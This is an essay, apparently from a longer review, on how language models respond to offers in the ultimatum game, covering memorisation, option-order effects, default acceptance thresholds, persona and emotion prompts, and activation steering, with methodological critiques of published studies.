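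Another way to look for recall is to search a model's stated reasons for telltale words, but this gives false alarms. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a simulated market experiment, searched 1,800 explanations by OpenAI's o3 for terms from the original human studies. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, but o3 used it while working out how to maximise its earnings. In an ultimatum test, "people usually reject offers below 30 per cent" would be much stronger evidence of recall than the word "fairness", which any responder might use.

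A more direct check is to name the game in the prompt for half the conversations. SILICA includes such a condition. If naming the game moves a model's threshold from 10 to 30, recall can alter its choices. If the threshold stays the same, the model may have recognised the game already, or its knowledge of the game may have no influence. We need the changed payoffs to tell which.

(Human subjects can have the same problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes.)

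### Disguising the game and reordering the options

Researchers also try to keep the model from recognising the game. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a model is less likely to notice that it is in a game, and so less likely to play by theory, if the prompt expresses the payoffs and choices in unfamiliar terms. For an ultimatum game, the prompt might describe two firms that can share a delivery contract only if the second agrees to the first's terms. SILICA contains one version of each game with a new story and new labels but the same payoffs, and another that also changes the numbers.

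Barrie and Törnberg doubt that surface changes can hide a game's structure from a capable model, and they see an entirely new game as one solution. Teo would also have researchers search large public collections of text before the test to confirm that the game isn't in them. Telling a model to disregard what it has read is unlikely to work. *Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how economists can use such models, found substantial leakage even when models analysing congressional bills were told to ignore information after a certain date. Changing the payoff from rejection avoids much of this difficulty, since the test can work even when the model recognises the game.

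A new story is still useful as a check on consistency. Teo proposes at least five paraphrases of the same game, and expects recalled answers to vary with the wording more than human choices do. The amount of variation is weak evidence either way, because a thoroughly memorised answer could stay the same across any number of paraphrases, and a model that weighs the payoffs could misread an awkward sentence. But if the answers do vary, a single wording can't support a claim about the model's threshold.

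The order of the options can matter as much as the story, and its effect can be mistaken for memory. In SILICA's version of the word-matching game, agents in five models whose early moves Bin Tareaf could inspect agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially took this for recall of a known result. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, the same five models still converged on a shared name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, so some of the apparent recall had come from the list order.

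In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions without changing the wording or payoffs lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama-3.1. These figures don't apply to responders, because SILICA's main measure in the ultimatum game was the proposer's offer, but effects this large make it risky to test a responder with "accept" always listed first. If a model accepts $30 in 64 per cent of conversations when "accept" comes first and in 30 per cent when "reject" does, its threshold is below $30 with the first order and above $30 with the second.

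Experimenters should run every offer at both payoffs, with "accept" and "reject" listed in both orders, and report the thresholds for each order separately before averaging them. A model that always picks the first option will accept every offer at any payoff when "accept" is listed first, as Qwen3-8B did, and reject every offer when "reject" is listed first.

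## What language models accept by default, and how stakes and opponents change it

Published tests of default models rarely include these controls, so they show what models answer much more clearly than why. In the fullest comparison so far, average minimum acceptable offers ranged from 0.2 per cent of the amount being split to nearly half.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and few measured what a default model would accept for itself. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models predict what named people would do, which reveals little about the models' own thresholds. A typical prompt described Mr. Wagner offering Ms. Huang $4 out of $10 and stopped just before her decision. The researchers compared the probabilities the model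 gave to "accept" and "reject" for eleven offers and 10,000 pairs of names. The largest of the five models, text-davinci-002, produced an acceptance curve that resembled people's, while the smaller ones accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer. The largest model also predicted that men would accept $2 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, and that women would accept $2 from a man only 20 per cent of the time.

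Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play each other for five rounds, dividing $100 in each round. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Over 400 games, GPT-4 rejected about 139 of 2,000 offers. Of those rejections, 72 came in the third round, and the model's written reasoning for all 72 mentioned the hope of better offers later. Only one came in the last round, when rejecting could no longer lead to better offers. These rejections look almost entirely strategic, though a prompt that asks for payoff maximisation would push any responder that way.

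Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, asked two versions of ChatGPT to play each role in six games, 30 times per role. The newer version always proposed an equal split, but the minimum offer it stated as responder varied between sessions. Across the games, the chatbots' choices best fitted maximising the equally weighted average of their own payoff and the other player's. A player who did exactly this would never reject an offer, because every accepted split of $100 is worth 50 to it and a rejection is worth 0.

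Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns but not to strategic risk*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 to advise a user whether to accept actual offers. For €1 out of €10, their regression implies that the model advised rejection about 0.3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7 per cent at 1 and 11.6 per cent at 1.5. They suggest an emotional reading, in which "warm" models retaliate and "cold" ones calculate, but also mention a mechanical one, which fits these figures well. A rejection rate of 4.7 per cent at a temperature of 1 implies that the model's score for "accept" is about 3 points higher than its score for "reject". If that gap stays the same, the temperature formula gives rejection rates of 0.2 per cent at 0.5 and 11.8 per cent at 1.5.

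The presence of a proposer made a small difference. When Schmidt and colleagues offered the same two outcomes as a plain choice, without a proposer, advice to reject the unequal one almost disappeared at every temperature. But the model usually got the game's payoffs wrong. It answered €7 eight of the ten times it was asked what a responder who accepts €2 ends up with, and it was wrong every time about what the responder gets after a rejection.

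### Minimum shares in six models

Araujo and Uhlig provide the fullest evidence on default models. They asked six models for the lowest acceptable share of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model answered either for itself or for a person it was advising, and the proposer was either a person or another AI. They first ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, then reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little. The third and fourth columns below give changes in percentage points from regressions on the size of the pie, and the regression for the fourth column also includes the types of player.

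| Model | Mean minimum share | Change for each tenfold increase in the pie | Change when advising a person | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.0 | −0.4 | 795 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | +2.7 | −9.8 | 1,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | −5.8 | −1.5 | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 16.5% | −6.6 | −11.4 | 710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | −4.9 | +29.6 | 597 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | +0.4 | −3.3 | 1,365 |

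Four of the six averages are well below the roughly 30 per cent at which people often start to refuse. The two higher ones belong to the smallest models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models also come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

The small Llama's average of 36.3 per cent combines two different responses. When it advised a person, the fitted minimum was 50 per cent at every stake, so it seems to have followed a rule about equal splits rather than weighing money against fairness. When it played for itself against another AI, the minimum fell from about 23 per cent of $10 to about 4 per cent of $1,000. Mistral's answers also centred on an equal split, but they varied widely, and neither the stakes nor the players explained more than about 2 per cent of the variation.

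In a later revision of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Araujo and Uhlig replaced the third of their main findings. They had stressed how much money the models give up as proposers, and now stress that the models' very generous offers reflect fear of rejection. Both versions include the finding that matters for responders, which is that behaviour varies between models but is predictable from the stakes and the players.

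### How the size of the pie matters

The regression for DeepSeek shows how to read the third column. It is

minimum share = 23.68 − 6.62 × *A*,

where *A* counts how many times the pie has grown tenfold from $10. At $10, *A* is 0 and the predicted minimum is 23.68 per cent. Each extra zero on the pie takes off 6.62 percentage points.

| Pie | *A* | Predicted minimum share | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
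| $10 | 0 | 23.7% | $2.37 |
| $100 | 1 | 17.1% | $17 |
| $1,000 | 2 | 10.4% | $104 |
| $10,000 | 3 | 3.8% | $382 |

The minimum falls by more than four-fifths as a share of the pie but rises 160-fold in dollars. A responder who followed this line would therefore turn down $300 out of $10,000 but accept $3 out of $10. The size of the pie explains about a third of the variation in DeepSeek's answers.

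A single slope can also hide differences between pairings of players. With one slope for all pairings, Llama 3.3's minimum share rises by 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in the pie. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, which gives each pairing its own slope, traces the whole rise to games in which the model played for itself against another AI. Its minimum in those games rose from about 2 per cent of $10 to 36 per cent of $1,000. In the other three pairings, it started near 7 per cent and fell by about 3 points for each tenfold increase. Gemma's minimum fell most steeply when it advised a person facing another person, from about 35 per cent of $10 to 6 per cent of $1,000.

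People's behaviour also depends on the stakes, though economists took some time to detect this. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, varied the pie 25-fold, from about 2.5 hours' wages to 62.5, and had each responder face ten different anonymous proposers. Responders rejected 25.6 per cent of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16.0 per cent at the middle stakes and 13.6 per cent at the highest. The first round, the closest to a one-shot game, showed no reliable difference, with responders rejecting 3 of 14 such offers at the lowest stakes, 1 of 20 at the middle and 4 of 15 at the highest. With so few low offers, the study could easily have missed a first-round effect.

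Steffen Andersen and colleagues avoided that problem in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), the experiment mentioned earlier whose instructions encouraged low offers. Rejections fell close to zero as the amount at stake rose.

The closest human counterpart to Araujo and Uhlig's question is an experiment by Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan, which Slonim and Roth describe in a footnote. Participants stated the lowest offer they would accept. The average stayed at about 20 per cent for pies of up to $100, which participants had some chance of being paid. It was lower for hypothetical pies of $1,000 and $1 million. DeepSeek's and Gemma's minimums also fall as the pie grows, but DeepSeek's already drops by more than 6 percentage points between $10 and $100, a range over which the human average did not change.

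Slonim and Roth argue that a larger pie makes punishment more expensive for people, so responders punish less unless the satisfaction of punishing grows as fast as the cost. This explanation is hard to apply to a model that receives nothing at any stake. The model may be pursuing the stated sums, or it may have learned from its training text that people don't turn down hundreds of dollars on principle.

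### Human or AI on the other side

Whether the proposer was a human or an AI had no consistent effect. With a human proposer, the average minimum was higher for the small Llama (by 13 points) and DeepSeek (by 6), lower for Llama 3.3 (by 15) and Gemma (by 3), and within 2 points for the other two models. The difference for Llama 3.3 comes almost entirely from the high minimums it set for AI proposers when the pie was large.

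Results for human responders are mixed too. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts don't specify who, if anyone, benefits from an AI proposer's share, so models may have differed in whether they treated a refusal as taking $8 from someone or from no one.

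### Advising a person, or choosing different words?

When a model acted for a person, its average minimum fell in five of the six cases and rose by 30 points in the small Llama. The wording of the prompt also changed, so these results don't show that most models bargain less hard for a user than for themselves. The model was asked for the lowest share "that I should accept" when it advised a person, and the lowest share "that you would accept" when it played for itself. The first is a request for a recommendation and the second for a prediction of the model's own behaviour, and people might well answer the two differently about themselves. DeepSeek's drop of 11 points may come from acting for a person, from the word "should", or from both.

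An experimenter needs four prompts instead of two to separate the effect of asking "should" or "would" from the effect of whom the model is playing for. Two prompts would ask an adviser what the user should accept and what the model would accept on the user's behalf. The other two would ask a model playing for itself what it should accept and what it would accept. Suppose the minimums were 10 and 20 per cent for the adviser, and 11 and 21 per cent for the model playing for itself. The wording would then account for 10 percentage points and whom the model was playing for would account for 1. With only the original two prompts, the experimenter would have seen an 11-point gap and attributed all of it to whom the model was playing for.

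Missing answers are a further problem because an average over the remaining answers depends on which combinations are missing. Sixteen combinations give 800 answers at 50 repetitions each and 1,600 at 100. GPT-5 mini has 795, almost a full set of 800. Gemma and Llama 3.3 each have exactly 1,400, which would fit two whole combinations missing at 100 repetitions. For DeepSeek, the regressions have no estimate for the extra effect of having people on both sides, as would happen if one of the four pairings produced no valid answers.

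The answer format may have caused some of these losses. The models limited to 200 tokens gave their rationale before their threshold, so a model that discussed fairness at length could run out of tokens before giving a threshold. If such discussions tend to lead to high thresholds, the published averages are too low.

The request for reasons may matter, since Mei and colleagues found that chatbots became significantly more generous when asked to explain their choices. The prompts also never state that the game is played only once. Some of the rationales that Araujo and Uhlig collected, from both roles, invoke tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, so some of the higher minimums could be strategic. Like most of the evidence on default models, these are stated minimums, not decisions on actual offers.

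### Newer models

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment in June 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five models' minimums fell as the stakes rose. Acting for a person raised every model's minimum, by 11 to 26 points, whereas Araujo and Uhlig mostly found that it lowered the minimum. Gu attributes this to training that leads models to behave as if they were human.

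The conflict may reflect a real difference between consumer products and the mostly small, downloadable models in the original. But if Gu kept the original wording, the effect could again come from "should" and "would". The sample size is also puzzling, because Gu reports 8,532 responder answers, while five models, sixteen combinations and ten repetitions make only 800.

Other work from 2026 adds little on defaults. The scores that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show the lowest offers those models would actually accept. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Andersen's high-stakes design, but only as proposers. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a better format, in which agents with neutral personas accept or reject an actual offer out of 100 tokens, but only as a baseline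 for experiments on changing their behaviour. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues tested 17 open models, but assigned them personalities. Nobody appears to have published a test of default acceptance thresholds in the frontier models released in the second half of 2026.

Broad claims about "language models" deserve caution because there is so little evidence. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that models reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. But GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything without that instruction, and GPT-4o's stated minimum of $1 suggests that it would too.

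### Three readings of a low threshold

A model that accepts almost any offer may be maximizing its payoff, repeating the answer from game theory, or too agreeable to refuse. In the standard game, all three would lead it to accept.

GPT-5 mini looks most like a payoff maximiser. The lowest offer it would accept was close to zero at every stake, as expected of a responder that cares only about money, and as a proposer it offered 7.5 per cent on average. A model whose minimum starts at 24 per cent and falls as the pie grows is not behaving like a payoff maximiser, even if its minimum ends up near zero.

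But game theory's textbook solution is also to make low offers and accept any offer. Most of the rationales for near-zero minimums and offers use backward induction and label the result subgame-perfect. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the rationales that a "parrot mode" plays little or no role, but they define it as copying responses from the experimental literature, which leaves out copying the theory.

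There is evidence that an older model, GPT-4, played rationally by recalling the theory. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) put offers of 0 to 10 units to GPT-4 and found that it played the classic game rationally, sometimes mentioning the ultimatum game in its reasoning. The researchers then added a turn, in which the second player replied with a counter-offer that the first player could accept or reject. This final decision is the same as in the classic game, since any positive amount still beats nothing, but GPT-4 did not fully carry over its rational play. A model that had merely learned to prefer more money should have played rationally in both games. However, the first player in the longer game has just had its own proposal turned down, which gives it a reason for resentment that an ordinary responder lacks.

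The case for agreeableness rests on models that offer a lot as proposers and ask for little as responders. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against another AI, offered about 92 per cent of $10 and would accept about 2 per cent. Neither greed nor game theory explains such a high offer. But when the same model advised a person, it offered only about 20 per cent of $10, and against other AIs it demanded over a third of $1,000, so agreeableness can't be a fixed trait of the model. It is also unclear whether training makes models more or less agreeable. Araujo and Uhlig conjecture that human feedback makes them too generous, while Gu credits the same kind of training with moving them towards human norms, which would mean higher minimum acceptable offers.

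Changing the payoffs from rejection would distinguish the three. In both games below, the offer is 20 points out of 100. In the first, rejecting gives the responder 40 and the proposer nothing, as in Bin Tareaf's test. In the second, rejecting gives the responder nothing and the proposer 150. The agreeable responder values both players' payoffs equally, as Mei and colleagues' chatbots seemed to.

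| Responder | Rejection pays responder 40, proposer 0 | Rejection pays responder 0, proposer 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Reject | Accept |
| Repeats the textbook solution | Accept | Accept |
| Agreeable | Accept | Reject |

For the agreeable responder, accepting is worth 50, the average of 20 and 80, in both games, while rejecting is worth 20 in the first game and 75 in the second. Bin Tareaf has run only the first game, in which Qwen3-8B accepted every offer. That result rules out payoff maximisation for Qwen3-8B but leaves the other two readings open. The second game would distinguish between them.

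## How personas, emotions and internal steering change rejection

Adding a few sentences about personality to the prompt can change which offers a model refuses. So can telling the model to feel sad, or directly changing its internal activity while it processes the prompt. Researchers have used these methods mostly to make models imitate people more closely, but the results also bear on whether a model without these changes has any preference about unfair offers that it could act on.

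### A selfishness persona in 17 models

Ferraz and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They gave 17 open models a persona at one of five levels of the dark factor of personality, a trait psychologists use to summarise selfish and malicious tendencies. At the lowest level, the prompt told the model that it rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. At the highest, the prompt told the model to pursue its own interests ruthlessly and said it might even enjoy other people's suffering. Every responder faced the same offer, €8 out of €40, with no record of earlier games. Each model answered 1,000 times per level at each of two temperatures.

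| Persona | Accepted €8 of €40 |
|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 68.9% |
| 2 | about 78% |
| 3 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 85.9% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 75.4% |

(The figure for level 2 is calculated from the overall average.)

That overall average was 80.0 per cent, against 81.0 per cent for people who answered the same question, a difference that was not statistically significant. The match is little evidence about default models, because the 80 per cent is an average over five personas in equal numbers. With only the two extreme personas, the average would have been 72 per cent, and with only the middle three it would have been 85. Few individual models were close to the average. Five accepted every time, whatever the persona, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted less than 20 per cent of the time.

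The experiment included runs without a persona, but they are hard to use. The working paper's overall acceptance rate of 80.4 per cent covers 34,000 more responses than the journal version's 80.0 per cent, exactly the number of no-persona runs. If those runs account for the difference, about 82 per cent of them ended in acceptance. However, the no-persona responder prompt printed in the working paper is a copy of the proposer's, including the question about which split to propose. This is probably a printing error, since the same arithmetic for proposers gives about 70 per cent fair offers, and identical prompts should have produced similar figures in both roles. Even so, the printed prompt includes an instruction to consider only acceptance and payoff and to ignore values, so these runs do not show how a model responds by default.

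### Do selfish people refuse more often?

Whether the models' pattern resembles the human one depends on how selfish people respond to unfair offers, and Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves on this. They write in their introduction that people who score high on the dark factor accept unfair offers more readily, and they predicted the same for models. In their results section, they write that such people reject unfair offers more often.

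The human data support the second statement. They come from a German online study in which 2,087 people imagined receiving the €8 offer. Each increase of one standard deviation in the dark factor multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.40, which would lower an 81 per cent chance of accepting to 63 per cent. In the models, the same increase multiplied the odds by 1.20, which would raise an 80 per cent chance to 83 per cent.

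The dark factor covers malice as well as greed, so selfish people may refuse €8 because doing so costs the proposer €32. The finding fits the evidence that some people who refuse low offers are spiteful rather than fair-minded.

The confusion about direction seems to have shaped a follow-up test, in which Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models stronger personas that spelled out what each level of selfishness implied for a responder. The least selfish persona was described as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even if it meant losing money, and the most selfish as considering €8 objectively better than nothing. With the original personas, the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance in these five models was −0.29, close to the −0.31 found in humans. With the stronger personas, it rose to +0.46, and every model's acceptance rates moved further from the human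 rates.

Ferraz and colleagues see a trade-off here, in which making a model more sensitive to personality makes it less humanlike. A simpler explanation is that the stronger personas described selfish people wrongly and the models followed the description. The result does show how easily a prompt can set a responder's policy. (The close match under the original personas is not typical. Among the twelve models whose answers varied at all, the average correlation was +0.09.)

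### Flat averages and changing explanations

Ferraz and colleagues' breakdown of the variation in responders' choices suggests that personas changed those choices in different ways in different models, so that much of the effect cancelled out in the average. The persona alone explained 4 per cent of the variation and the model 42 per cent, but the combination of the two explained another 26 per cent. In Qwen2.5, acceptance fell steeply as the persona became more selfish, with a correlation of −0.69. Five other models accepted less than half the time at the least selfish level. Ferraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the small average effect that personas change how responders justify their choices but not the choices themselves.

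The justifications changed much more uniformly. The share containing the word "fairness" fell from 89 per cent at the least selfish level to 9 per cent at the most selfish, while the share containing "gain" rose from 30 to 73 per cent. But the prompt told the model to give its decision first and then explain it in terms of its personality. A model could do this by borrowing words from the persona, whatever had produced the decision, so the change in vocabulary is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently.

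Ferraz and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, collecting 200 responses from each as responder. GPT-5.1 accepted every time under every persona, while GPT-4.1 switched erratically between accepting and rejecting. As proposers, both made only fair offers under the two least selfish personas and only unfair ones under the other three. The personas therefore affected GPT-5.1's offers but not its decisions as a responder.

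Because there was only one offer, GPT-5.1's threshold could have moved anywhere below 20 per cent undetected. *Proposal Allocation Ratio as a Moderator of Interpersonal Responsibility Effects*, a study of human responders, notes that people differ most in their responses to offers between 20 and 35 per cent. The €8 offer is at the bottom of that range, which suggests that offers of €10 and €12 would have given the personas more room to affect GPT-5.1's decisions.

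### Greedy, fair and selfless players

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave each player a greedy, fair or selfless persona and varied how the players reasoned. Players answered directly, reasoned step by step, or used theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, wants and intends. Players using theory of mind applied it to themselves, the other player or both. Each of six models played ten $10 games for each of the 45 combinations of personas and reasoning methods, for a total of 2,700 games.

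A refusal in these games led to a new offer, for up to five rounds, so most refusals could still benefit the player who refused and don't count as costly rejections in the one-shot sense. Only a refusal in the fifth round left both players with nothing, so the share of games without a deal is the rate of these final refusals. Among the pairings with the most deals, two fair players always reached one, a greedy proposer and a selfless responder failed in 5 per cent of games, and two greedy players failed in 6.3 per cent (19 of 300). In most games between two greedy players, one of them must have agreed to a split it had been told not to like.

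We can't tell from the fair pairing how a fair persona treats a low offer, because fair proposers generally offered about half. Responders with a fair persona received low offers only when a greedy proposer happened to make them. A fixed schedule of offers would have given all three types of responder the same low offers.

Yadav and colleagues report that theory-of-mind reasoning brought the models closer to human norms. These norms are cut-offs they chose from the literature, following a similar scheme in Sreedhar and Chilton's earlier simulation of the game with player personalities. For example, a greedy responder should end up with at least 60 per cent. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for dependence between games played under the same conditions, the persona effects largely remained, but most effects of the reasoning methods did not. The evidence that personas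 matter is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about theory of mind.

They also found that agents nearly always picked a strategy that suited their persona, yet greedy and selfless agents fell short of the shares expected of them. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences holds the models back from extreme behaviour. That is possible, but a greedy responder can also miss a 60 per cent target because the proposer won't offer that much. (In October 2026 they corrected the analysis of strategies, which had compared some combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred.)

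### Sadness and disgust

Psychologists have found that sad or disgusted people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood. *Sparks of Rationality* tests whether the same holds for six open models, two of them with their reasoning mode both on and off. The pies ran from $5 to $15 in whole dollars, and each model received every whole-dollar offer below half, 47 in total, with shares ranging from $1 of $15 to $7 of $15. Each offer came in several wordings, some of which told the model to maximise its payoff.

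The researchers induced emotions in two ways. They either described an emotional state in the prompt and asked the model to simulate it, or added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity without mentioning the emotion in the prompt. Sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate in most of the models. The clearest exception was the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, where the rejection rate rose less or fell.

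The study's charts show the effects as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses, with a correction for small samples. This measure is hard to translate into a threshold, and it can mislead when a model rarely rejects anything. A rise in the rejection rate from 20 to 40 per cent gives a *g* of about 0.45, while an equal rise from 1 to 21 per cent gives about 0.67. Comparing an emotion's effect across models therefore requires the rejection rates themselves, preferably at each offer.

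A more serious problem is that every offer in the set was unfair, so a higher rejection rate could mean that sadness makes the model more sensitive to unfairness or just more inclined to answer "reject". The second explanation is plausible because, in a different task from the same study, a prompt describing fear led Qwen3-4B to reject every gamble that involved a possible loss, no matter how large the possible gain. Adding equal and generous splits to the set would distinguish the two. If sadness also makes the model reject $5 out of $10, its rejections of $2 are poor evidence of a concern for fairness.

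The two methods also seem to work differently. In tasks about risk, describing the emotion in the prompt had very large effects, which milder wording did not reliably reduce. For example, a model told to feel only mild fear never gambled. Changing the internal activity had smaller effects that grew gradually as the change was made stronger. At high strengths, the model stopped responding properly to the payoffs. After an emotional prompt, the model's written reasoning calmly discussed how a frightened person should choose, but after an internal change the reasoning itself sounded frightened.

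The first pattern looks a lot like acting on request. The researchers suggest that emotion effects in the ultimatum game were so consistent partly because the game and its human results appear often in training text. So a model told that it is sad may reject an offer because its training text describes sad people doing so.

### Changing the activity inside a model

Internal steering changes a model's activations instead of telling it how to behave. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text so far. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. If an experimenter changes these numbers partway through, the answer can change even when the prompt stays the same.

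One way to decide what to change is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of situation apart from the activations. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe calculates a score

score = **w** · **h** + *b*,

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it makes the score go up. To steer the model, the experimenter replaces **h** with

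**h**′ = **h** + λ**ŵ**,

where **ŵ** is the same direction scaled to length 1 and λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model the other way.

The other common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rewrite the activations as a list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, so people can often attach a meaning to each one. The experimenter raises or lowers a chosen feature, converts the list back into activations, and lets the model continue from there. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a trait, so it can find features that nobody was looking for.

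*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* applies both tools to Llama 3.3 70B and compares them with prompting. Forty agents, all copies of the same model, accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. The table shows the approximate offer at which they switched from rejecting to accepting.

| Condition | Accepted offers from about |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 |
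| Altruistic persona | 10 (the lowest offer) |
| Six worked examples in the prompt | 10 to 40, depending on the examples |
| Steering with a probe | 30 to 60, depending on strength |

The worked examples were invented decisions with reasons attached, and the experimenters varied how many of the six ended in acceptance. Their effect was about as large as the probe's, so steering had less of an advantage in this game than in a lottery, where the same kind of examples barely moved the model. (Without any intervention, the model refused more than its stated minimum would suggest. Araujo and Uhlig found that Llama 3.3 named 10 per cent on average, though their prompts were very different.)

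The autoencoder's most active features during the game had labels such as payoff structures in social contexts, cooperation versus competition, and the language of offers and counteroffers. A less active feature concerned descriptions of research experiments, which suggests that the model had some representation of being in a study. Another language model wrote these labels based on the text that activates each feature, so they are informed guesses. When the experimenters boosted an altruism feature, it became the most active one, as expected if the intervention worked.

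### What did the probe find?

To train the probe, which is meant to measure altruism, the researchers labelled every accepted offer "high altruism" and every rejected offer "low altruism". The probe therefore learned to separate offers the model accepts from offers it rejects, whatever the reason. A model that accepts 10 tokens because 10 is more than nothing gets the same label as one that accepts out of concern for the proposer.

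The labelling also conflicts with the study's description of the default model. That model accepted only offers above about 30, which the researchers call slightly more altruistic than perfect rationality. But a perfectly rational, self-interested responder accepts any positive offer, so if accepting is altruistic, the default model was less altruistic than such a responder.

The probe may have learned the size of the offer rather than the decision. The default model mostly accepts large offers and mostly rejects small ones, so a probe that detected only the size of the offer would also classify most trials correctly. The probe's 82 per cent accuracy on new trials is compatible with either explanation. If it did learn the size of the offer, steering would make the model treat an offer of 30 as though it were larger or smaller, without changing the model's attitude to fairness. Researchers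 could rule this out by training the probe only on trials with the same offer, say 30, where the model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects.

The strongest steering produced thresholds of up to 60 tokens, and at 60 the model refuses an equal split. A dislike of being behind can't explain those refusals, because it never raises the threshold above one half, but a general push towards rejection can. A useful follow-up would apply the same steering in the dictator game. If the direction represents concern for others, pushing the model along it should make it give more away. If it represents only acceptance, steering should have no consistent effect, since the dictator has nothing to accept.

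### What should a fair or a kind responder do?

All of these experiments have the same ambiguity. A trait that seems to have one obvious effect on a responder often has two, as the table shows for an offer of €8 out of €40.

| Persona | Reason to accept | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Rejection destroys €40 that could do both players some good | The split breaks a norm worth upholding |
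| Kind | Rejection would cost the proposer €32 | Greedy proposers may treat others the same way |
| Greedy | €8 is more than nothing | Holding out may bring a better offer, if another round follows |
| Malicious | €8 is more than nothing | Rejection hurts the proposer more than the responder |

Researchers have made opposite predictions from almost the same trait. Yadav and colleagues expected greedy responders to hold out for at least 60 per cent, which makes sense when a refusal leads to another offer. In their stronger prompts, Ferraz and colleagues had selfish responders take whatever they could get, which makes sense in a one-shot game if selfishness means greed alone.

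Ferraz and colleagues' original personas combine several of these reasons in one description. The least selfish persona values fairness, which favours rejecting, but also cooperation and avoiding harm, which favour accepting. The most selfish wants money but may enjoy hurting people. The middle persona balances its own interests with those of others, and accepting €8 serves both, which could explain why acceptance was highest there. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training makes models resist the most selfish personas. That might explain why acceptance fell for those personas, but not why it was lowest for the least selfish one.

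Human data are of limited help in choosing between predictions. The nearest human equivalent of a kind persona is an agreeable person, and *Proposal Allocation Ratio as a Moderator of Interpersonal Responsibility Effects* reports that earlier studies found conflicting results on whether agreeable people reject offers more or less often than others.

Before running the experiment, the experimenter should write down a prediction for each persona at each offer, including the equal split. Otherwise any result can look like success, because a fair persona's rejection can be explained as enforcing a norm and its acceptance as cooperation. People who know the rules but not the model's answers could supply the predictions by reading each persona and marking which offers such a person would refuse. If they disagree about a persona, its description is too vague to test.

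Another solution is to describe the preference instead of the character. A prompt could tell the model that it values each dollar it receives at 1 and loses 0.5 for each dollar by which the other player is ahead. This is the Fehr–Schmidt function with α at 0.5, and it implies that the model should reject offers below 25 per cent of the total and accept larger ones. If the model does so, it can carry out a stated preference. This ability matters for an agent that will bargain for someone, but the test doesn't show what the model would do without the instruction.

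Changing the payoffs can separate personas that behave alike in the standard game. In the game where rejecting $20 out of $100 pays the proposer $150, a kind responder has a reason to reject and a greedy one doesn't. To separate greed from malice, the experimenter can let the responder keep its share and also reduce the proposer's for free, which a persona that is only greedy has no reason to do. Ferraz and colleagues cite a human experiment of this kind, in which people who scored high on the dark factor punished a great deal.

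### Does a large persona effect mean there is no preference?

Suppose a model accepts nearly every offer when told to be kind and refuses anything below 45 per cent when told to be fair. One interpretation is that the model has no preference of its own. It continues whatever character the prompt suggests, and its default behaviour is just the character it produces when the prompt doesn't suggest one. The other interpretation is that the model has a default preference but follows the instruction instead, just as a person hired to bargain for a client may refuse offers they would happily take for themselves.

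Both interpretations predict a large effect, so its size doesn't show which is right. Its suddenness doesn't help much either. In the lottery task, telling Llama 3.3 to be "barely" risk-taking changed nothing, while telling it to be "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble at very poor odds. This suggests that the model switched to playing a role instead of adjusting its usual behaviour a little, but that usual behaviour could have been either a real preference or another role.

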